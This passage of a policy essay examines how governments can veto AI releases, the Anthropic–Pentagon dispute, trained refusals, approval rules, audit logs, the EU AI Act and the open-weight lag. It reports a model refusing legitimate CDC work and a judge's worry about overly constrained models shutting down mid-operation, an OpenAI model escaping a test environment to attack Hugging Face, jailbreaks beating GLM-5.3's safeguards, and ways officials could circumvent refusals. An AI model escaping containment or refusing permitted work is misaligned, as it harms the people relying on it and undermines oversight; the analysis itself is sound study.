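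Nationality is also a poor guide to who is a terrorist. Restricting access by nationality would have excluded millions of harmless foreigners while admitting every American extremist. Verifying a user's biological expertise or a hospital's responsibility for its own network would be more closely related to the danger and would not depend on nationality.

Excluding foreigners also gives other countries a reason to stop depending on American models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the June order with American control of GPS. The United States once deliberately reduced the accuracy of civilian GPS and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If allies respond to AI controls in the same way, the American government will be able to block fewer foreign attackers from using powerful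 models, but it will still have its power over users at home.

### Proposals for a bounded veto

The case for letting a government block some releases is still strong. A developer has a financial reason to underestimate the danger of its own product. If it publishes the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens, nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic itself said after the June order that governments should have this power, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

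A few days before the order, the company's chief executive had proposed such a process. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced models with aircraft, which need safety tests before they can carry passengers. Qualified outside testers would examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
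- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment pointed to unacceptable risks. This power would cover only these four areas, and the law would have to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

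Limiting the veto to four risks benefits citizens, because a president could not lawfully block a model for criticising the government or helping protesters find lawyers. The limit is weakest for automated research, because almost any better model can speed up research and an official could claim that this makes some other danger worse. Amodei's essay also leaves open how much risk is unacceptable and which measures would prevent favouritism. If the government can withdraw a private tester's authorisation, for example, the tester may hesitate to contradict it.

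Under this plan, the June dispute would have depended on an assessment by outside testers. If they had confirmed Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things, the government would have had little basis for withdrawing Fable 5, but their findings could also have supported Sacks. A review before release would not have been enough, because the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. So the process also needs rules for handling new evidence.

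Congress was considering three related proposals in early December 2026. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
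| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval gives officials more power than a veto does. To veto a release, they must act and, if the law is well written, give reasons that a court can examine. If every release needs approval, they can delay a company they dislike by leaving its application unanswered. A deadline after which approval is automatic would reduce this problem, but it might let a dangerous model through if the agency has too few staff to review it in time.

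Evaluators inside a company could spot dangerous work long before release, which tests of a finished model can't do. They would also give the government the earliest possible view of new capabilities. All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order and whose head the president can dismiss. An agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would be better protected from a president who wanted to reward or punish particular companies.

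Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both proportionate remedies and a trusted process. The June case suggests what these might be. Officials could first ask a developer to block one dangerous behaviour, then to restrict the affected feature, and have the whole model withdrawn only if both measures failed. In a real emergency they might need to act within hours. A law could allow this but make any order expire after, say, two weeks unless a court extended it.

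### Controls on materials and other defences

Some measures against terrorism, such as screening DNA orders, don't restrict anyone's use of AI. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that customers have a legitimate reason for ordering anything dangerous. Even an attacker who gets perfect instructions from a model still has to obtain the material.

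Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the buyer's instructions came from a commercial model, a downloaded one or a textbook, and a new way around a model's safeguards does not weaken it. The state also learns much less from screening than it would from a log of conversations, because most people never order DNA and an order for a gene reveals little about the buyer's politics. If suppliers keep the records and report only suspicious orders, the state gains hardly any power over ordinary citizens.

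An attacker may get around this protection by finding a supplier that does not screen, dividing an order between several companies or disguising a sequence so that the software fails to recognise it. Screening every order, sharing warnings between suppliers and updating the software would close some of these gaps. If people could make long stretches of DNA at home, the machines that make it would have to do the screening.

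Materials matter for other weapons too. In Amazon's study of attack plans, a model gave non-experts significant help only with radiological weapons, which require a radioactive source. Hospitals and factories that hold such sources can lock them up and report thefts. Software attacks require no such material, so the closest substitute for securing it is to find and fix flaws quickly. Defenders need good models to do that, which is one reason restrictions on cyber models can be counterproductive.

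These measures can also change whether more intrusive ones are worthwhile. Suppose, to use invented figures, that terrorism and government misuse each cause 10 units of expected harm, and that a searchable register of AI users would cut the harm from terrorism by 5% (0.5 units) and raise the harm from government misuse by 2% (0.2 units). The register would then reduce total harm. But if better screening and locks had already cut the harm from terrorism to 3 units, the register would remove only 0.15 units and still add 0.2, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

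## Whether access controls can bind a government

A developer that bans a private user can rely on the police and courts to help enforce the ban. A government is much harder to restrict, because it can change the law that applies to the contract, buy from a competitor, force the supplier to cooperate, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

No access control can stop a government that is willing to do all of this and faces no opposition at home. But a control may delay the misuse, make it more expensive or force the government to act in public, which can be enough to stop it in a country with independent courts and elections. The controls that might do this are contract terms, refusals trained into the model, approval by several officials, logs held outside the executive, and statute. The most important test of contract terms so far was a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the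 US Department of Defense.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

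Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring software could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

The Pentagon did not at first treat the restrictions as a security problem. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

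In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

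Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted the two threats were inconsistent, since using the act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security.

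Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

*Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth's January order left little room for a rival to refuse the lawful-use clause. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His description is weak evidence of what the layer did, since he was writing angrily about a competitor. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude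 in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

However, Claude was not easy to replace. In late March the armed forces were still using it, mainly through a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, and had relied on it heavily in the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the label, was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei the day after Hegseth formally signed the label. "I think we are very close here," Michael wrote.

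### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The cases had opposite results, largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function or otherwise "manipulate" it |
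| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. At a hearing that week, a government lawyer had told her the government was worried that Anthropic would object to something the Pentagon was doing and "manipulate the software" to stop it.

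By the time Lin gave her final ruling in August, the government had backed away from much of this argument. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that section 3252 did not authorize Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

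Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reports that after one of Lin's rulings, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Her rulings did not affect the designation under the 2018 law, which only the Washington appeals court can review. That court had refused on 8 April to suspend the designation because, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during a war.

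In September the appeals court upheld the label, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. The majority reasoned that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do something. Anthropic decides through training what each new version of Claude will do, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. The company's good intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

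Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought words such as "sabotage" in the same list showed that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive acts, which would not include openly enforcing a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) likewise calls the law, as the majority reads it, potentially coercive. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

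On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

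The contract terms therefore restrained the Pentagon only while it was willing to accept them. Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public and led two courts to examine the government's reasons, but Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A smaller company might have given in. A government willing to break its word could have signed the terms and ignored them, since Anthropic could not see the government's prompts.

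### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the department's budget, but no voter chose Anthropic's directors. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, objects to a company working inside military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Opponents of the Trump administration could share this concern, because a developer with different politics could forbid the Justice Department to use its model to enforce civil-rights law.

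Commanders also need software that works when they expect it to. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If he was right, an executive in San Francisco might have had to decide during an attack whether the armed forces could use their own system. A Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the label but accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

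These are good reasons to choose another supplier but much weaker reasons to punish a company for saying no, because its refusal does not stop the government from buying the service elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. The argument about democracy would be stronger if one developer were so far ahead that its refusal alone decided national policy.

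Congress is also part of the elected government. When a defence secretary demands to use AI for anything the law does not forbid, he claims every power that legislators have not yet considered for the executive. His claim to speak for the voters is weakest when he wants to use AI to watch them, since people who fear surveillance may stop organising against the government before the next election.

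A defender of the Pentagon can reply that the remedy for an outdated law is a new law. A usage policy is a poor substitute, because a company can change it without a vote and may make exceptions for customers it likes. That is a good argument for legislation, but Congress may take years to act, and officials can already use the models. A company's restriction is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure, in place until legislators decide the question, than as a permanent right.

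### Personal data for sale

The government's purchase of personal data is an example of how a lawful use can still be abusive. Many phone apps record where their users go and pass the information to data brokers, which collect and sell it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling required a warrant for similar data it bought from a broker.

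Brokers often remove names from the data, but this gives little protection. A phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday usually belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. Analysts could already work this out for a few suspects. AI could do it for every phone in a city, add each person's purchases and public posts, and list everyone who attended both a mosque and an anti-government march.

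Each step in making that list might be lawful, so a clause permitting all lawful uses might permit the whole process. Other rules limit the records that American agencies may keep on citizens' political activities, but they have exceptions, and the executive writes some of them.

Amodei wants Congress to close this gap. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Even if such a bill became law, an agency might ask a contractor to buy the data, analyse it and sell only the conclusions. An effective ban would have to cover those conclusions too.

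### Refusals trained into the model

A model's refusal, unlike a contract term, takes effect as soon as an official types the request, even if the developer cannot see it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. Anthropic was right to change the refusals because they had obstructed officials with a legitimate purpose, but a developer could also change them for an agency with a bad purpose.

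Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. These rules would require models to follow the law, and would require models that do AI research to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build secret loyalties into other models. Several independent groups would try to make the model break these rules. Auditors would examine its training data and code for signs that someone had made it loyal to one person.

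Officials could get round such refusals by telling the model that a judge had signed a warrant, which it usually has no way to check. They could also divide a task between offices, so that one has the model transcribe recordings, another has it sort the transcripts by opinion and a third has it match names to addresses. They could require a more permissive version as a condition of the contract. If every developer said no, they could take an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it, which is far cheaper than building a new model.

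Fabien Roger's argument about insiders suggests that refusals are still useful against egregious orders, such as a plan to arrest the judges of the supreme court. But refusals can also harm legitimate users. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Anthropic's case, described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. A developer could reduce this danger by publishing what its model will refuse and letting the armed forces test those refusals in advance, because a commander can plan around a known limit. But disclosure might not protect the developer in the United States, since under the majority's reading even published refusals could count as manipulating the product.

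### Approval by several officials

If AI replaces the soldiers and clerks who might refuse an unlawful order, the law could require other people to approve orders before the AI carries them out. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It also proposes that armed forces buy these systems from several providers, so that one disloyal supplier cannot compromise all of them.

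Amodei would make fully autonomous weapons subject to legislation and court orders as well as commanders' orders. A legal review panel or the courts might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise and obey lawful oversight. He would also ban domestic use of these weapons, including by the police.

How well such rules work depends on who can dismiss the people giving approval. Suppose that an unlawful operation needs three approvals, and that each official independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. All three will agree only 12.5% of the time. But if the president can replace anyone who refuses, he can continue until he has three approvals. When an operation needs *k* approvals and each official agrees with probability *p*, the average number of dismissals is:

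*k(1 − p)/p*

That is three dismissals in this example, or 27 if each official has a 10% chance of agreeing. The rule no longer prevents the operation, but each person the president dismisses can tell a court or a newspaper why. If he chooses replacements for their loyalty, he may need few dismissals or none.

At least one approval should therefore come from someone outside the president's control, such as a judge. Waiting for that approval would take too long when shooting down a missile, but few operations against a country's own citizens have to begin within seconds. A president could still tell the armed forces to ignore the judge, but the people who maintain the systems would then know that the order was unlawful.

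### Logs held outside the executive

A court or the legislature's auditors could hold a copy of the log of officials' requests to a model, but intelligence agencies will object that this exposes secret operations.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text, and in practice nobody can change the text without changing the code. An agency could calculate each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

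*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)*

Changing one old entry would then change every later hash. The agency could keep the entries secret and send only the latest hash to a court each day. If a judge later ordered the agency to produce its log, the court could recalculate the hashes and find out whether anyone had altered it.

Auditing an agency's log of its requests to the model cannot detect requests that the agency never recorded. A bill from the company whose computers run the model would provide a rough check. If the bill is for 2 billion tokens and the log accounts for only 1.2 billion, an auditor can ask about the rest. A government that runs the model on its own computers receives no such bill, so auditors would need the right to inspect those computers.

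A president may find it simpler to remove the auditors. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. That September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A log held by people the president cannot remove, such as a legislature's staff, would be harder to neutralise this way.

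### The EU AI Act and its exemption for national security

A statute can bind every agency and supplier at once, so a government cannot escape it by changing developers. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most specific limits on what governments may do with AI. Article 5, whose bans took effect in February 2025, covers several practices that would be useful for repression:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
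- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of the person;
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions, religion or race.

The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. They normally need permission in advance from a court or an independent authority.

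The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 2 exempts these uses even when a private company carries them out. The exemption follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state. If a state later uses the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies.

An interior ministry could therefore try to avoid the bans by calling a protest movement a threat to national security. A court might disagree, but only if somebody discovered the surveillance and brought a case. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies when a government invokes national security. In 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications, partly because no body independent of the executive had authorised it.

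Even without claiming the exemption, a government may be able to avoid the Act's restrictions because of how narrowly they are written. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The Act restricts police use of live facial recognition more tightly than matching faces in recorded footage, so the legality of Hungary's law depended partly on how quickly the police matched the faces. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June despite the law.

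### Making the limits hard to remove

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power. It still thinks these safeguards could greatly reduce the danger, partly because leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. It also expects some safeguards to survive because no leader can remove them alone. These include government oversight and terms of service that a developer enforces technically.

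Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions on the Pentagon. Enforcement would have required the company to run the model itself or build in a way to block forbidden uses, and that would have given it the control over military operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking. No government is therefore likely to accept technical enforcement by a company for its most sensitive military work. Such enforcement is more realistic for a tax office or a police force, which have less need to hide their work from a supplier.

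Governments would also have to help create the limits on themselves. Forethought wants them to use procurement and law to require its safeguards of developers, give both the legislature and the executive enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects, and forbid the use of government AI for partisan ends. It argues that even powerful leaders have a reason to agree while nobody knows who will be able to abuse AI, because that person could be a rival.

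Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government regulatory or legal action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI that officials may use in that case, which would give them a better chance of contesting it. If a tax office used a model to find mistakes in a newspaper's accounts, the newspaper could use an equally good one to respond. Amodei suggests that this right could come from administrative law, due process or the constitutional right to a lawyer.

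A rule giving defendants access to a model as capable as the one prosecutors use would help most against selective enforcement, where the government has to bring a case that its target can contest. It would not help people who never learn that the government is watching them, and it would not give defendants the government's data. If prosecutors used a model that could write cyberattacks, giving every defendant full access to it would be reckless. The court could instead offer a version that kept its legal skill and refused dangerous requests, or the government could comply by using a weaker model itself.

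## Whether wide distribution protects citizens from the state

Contracts, statutes and outside auditors restrain a government only while somebody can enforce them. Some people would rather rely on citizens themselves, and argue that the best guard against tyranny is to give everyone strong AI. The argument has three premises:

1. Access to AI gives ordinary citizens real power, including power against their own government.
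2. People who use AI to defend will outmatch those who use it to attack.
3. Control of AI by a few institutions is more dangerous than misuse by some of its many users.

### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

The fullest recent statement of this view is *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 10 August 2026. He wants to deliver superintelligence to billions of people, and thinks competing interests will then check one another as they do in a democracy. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing.

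He supports the argument with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

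Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology. He wants developers to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. But he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

He relies on the police and armed forces to counter criminals and terrorists. They will have more computing power to run the same models, and sometimes more advanced models as well. But the state could use this advantage just as effectively against a newspaper as against a bomber, which weakens his claim that wide distribution protects citizens from tyranny. He could reply that a democracy needs a state stronger than any one citizen but weaker than all of them together. Citizens would then be safe only if they could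 act together, and giving each of them a personal assistant does not ensure that.

### Private use and early access for governments

Zuckerberg also proposes a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see what a user asks or give anyone else access to it. This would protect users from the state, because Meta would have no records to hand over. Meta's existing service is much less private. According to Axios, the company may use nearly every interaction to train its systems, although it recently added an incognito mode.

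A private mode would also hide a terrorist's requests. The essay recommends that developers help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, but Meta could not see conversations in this mode. It would have to rely on the model's refusals and on information from outside the conversation, such as payment details.

Zuckerberg's proposal for governments conflicts more directly with the balance of power. Developers would give the government technical staff and "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved before training ends. Government engineers could then strengthen critical systems without delaying the public release. Zuckerberg says this would not cause an imbalance of power, but he accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems".

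An unfinished model is usually weaker than the final version, but a late checkpoint could still be stronger than anything the public has. The essay proposes no rule that would keep intelligence agencies from using such a checkpoint to break into phones.

### Meta's interests and Wroe's reply

Meta would profit from much of this programme. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton points out that Zuckerberg wants legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's answers), which would let Meta benefit from its rivals' work. Looser rules on training data would help Meta in lawsuits over the works it has used. Newton also reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 through political committees that fight state AI laws. Newton has a possible conflict of interest, since his fiancé works at Anthropic.

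Zuckerberg's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the harms he says least about, though it does not make his argument wrong. Newton finds no explanation of how the plan would handle an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg also controls Meta, which would distribute the AI, but he has promised its independent directors the authority to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them.

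David Wroe, a fellow at ASPI, the Australian institute that studied China's AI censorship, replied to Zuckerberg in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He compares Zuckerberg's plan to giving 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping the good ones outshoot the bad. Nuclear deterrence was hard to keep stable even with two main players. Wroe thinks billions of players might go through a period of destructive attacks before reaching a stable balance, if they reached one at all.

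Wroe's main objection is that Zuckerberg offers a false choice. He writes that the alternative to unrestricted access is careful regulation by accountable, elected governments, and that nobody proposes unlimited access for governments while everyone else goes without. This is a good reply where the government is accountable, but it offers little to people who live under an autocracy. Elected governments can also escape scrutiny for a time. The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 without publishing its evidence, and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" left the company with no say over surveillance that Congress had not yet considered.

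Wroe also argues that if Zuckerberg has to exempt biology, his strategy cannot be very reliable against cyberattacks. But biology and cyberattacks can reasonably have different rules, since a software company can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The exemption does show that wide distribution is not safe in itself. Its safety depends on what people can do with the model and how quickly others can respond.

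### What access gives a citizen

A superintelligent lawyer is useful only if the judge is free to rule against the government. In a country with independent courts, it could help a small newspaper fight a tax case against a ministry with hundreds of staff. If the judge takes orders from the president, the newspaper will lose however good its arguments are. The first premise is therefore weakest in the countries where citizens most need protection.

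Computing power also limits what citizens can do with a model they are free to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a report on the Chinese site IT Home, the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Holding even the compressed version takes at least ten data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each.

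A newspaper could rent the chips, but it would then depend on a company the government can pressure. It might also have to rent them abroad. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and AI chips in 30 of them. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China about 15%.

More computing power for citizens would not remove all of the state's advantages. In the earlier example of a country with 50 million adults, a ministry could read everyone's messages with AI for $20,000 a day. If each adult spent 10 cents a day on AI, together they would spend $5 million a day, or 250 times as much. The ministry could still watch them, because it has their messages and a police force, and because they would be using AI for unrelated things such as homework, recipes and business plans.

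Smaller models can run without a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that ran on a consumer graphics card in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone who wants to depend on no company may therefore be about a year behind. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the strongest models can handle tasks eight times as long as year-old models can. A year-old model may still be good enough to translate a leaked document or draft an appeal for a prisoner, but it would be a poor defence against an agency that uses the newest model to break into phones.

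The clearest benefit of open weights is that nobody can disable them remotely. When Anthropic shut off two models after the government's order in June, people running an open model on their own computers kept their access. Their use also leaves no log with a developer. A police state can still ban the files and search laptops, but it has to find the users one by one. Open weights give citizens a minimum level of private AI that is hard to remove, which is valuable even if the state always has better models.

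### Attack and defence with the same model

Zuckerberg's claim that defenders will win is most plausible for software. In the summer of 2026, according to Platformer, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face used open models to repair its weaknesses. More secure software also protects citizens from the state, because police hackers can no longer use a flaw once a phone maker fixes it.

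In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model with very strong hacking skills. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and says its own safeguards withstood the same attacks. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

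However, attackers can learn from defenders' work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Merely loading a malicious page could let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. More defenders would not have protected users between a fix's publication and its delivery, but faster updates would have.

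In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers why this has not yet led to disaster. He had earlier argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 became public. After companies disclosed a wave of critical flaws in October, he largely kept to this view but admitted he was nervous. He also notes that an attack like the one on Firefox takes several steps, including getting people to visit the page.

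The evidence so far supports a modest version of the second premise. Defenders have coped, at considerable expense, with an open model that can write serious attacks. But this evidence covers only a few months and does not include pathogens, for which defenders would need vaccines and hospital beds as well as good models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with an index of general ability. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

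Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two older open models.

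| What the researchers measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking skills, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because some developers train their models to do well on the public tests. All these figures compare open models with closed models that companies had released or announced, so open models are probably further behind the strongest unreleased models.

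Models that anyone can download still lag behind closed models in hacking skill, but they have improved quickly. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to selected partners six months earlier.

### What a lag of months means for access control

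If open models catch up in three to seven months, identity checks and trusted access can keep an ability from private attackers for about that long. After that, an attacker can download a model that has it. The delay is still useful if defenders spend it finding vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that it took about five months for a comparable open model to appear.

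Five months is far too short to prepare for an engineered pathogen. If open models can soon provide the same help with pathogens as closed ones, restricting the closed models achieves little unless governments use the delay to control access to materials such as made-to-order DNA.

The lag also weakens the case for controls that give the state lasting power over citizens. A permanent register of AI users would cover everyone but protect only against abilities that open models had not yet matched.

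A country cannot easily lengthen the lag on its own. If the United States had banned the release of Ergo's weights, attackers could still have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. An effective ban would need China's agreement, and Wroe thinks the two countries should negotiate restraint.

The same lag limits how far the state can get ahead of its citizens. With the four-month doubling time, a government using the best public model can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as a citizen can with an open model three months behind. If Zuckerberg's plan gave the government a comparable model two months before its public release, the factor would rise to about 2.4. Without open models, the gap would depend entirely on what access companies and officials chose to allow.

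### When a government downloads the weights

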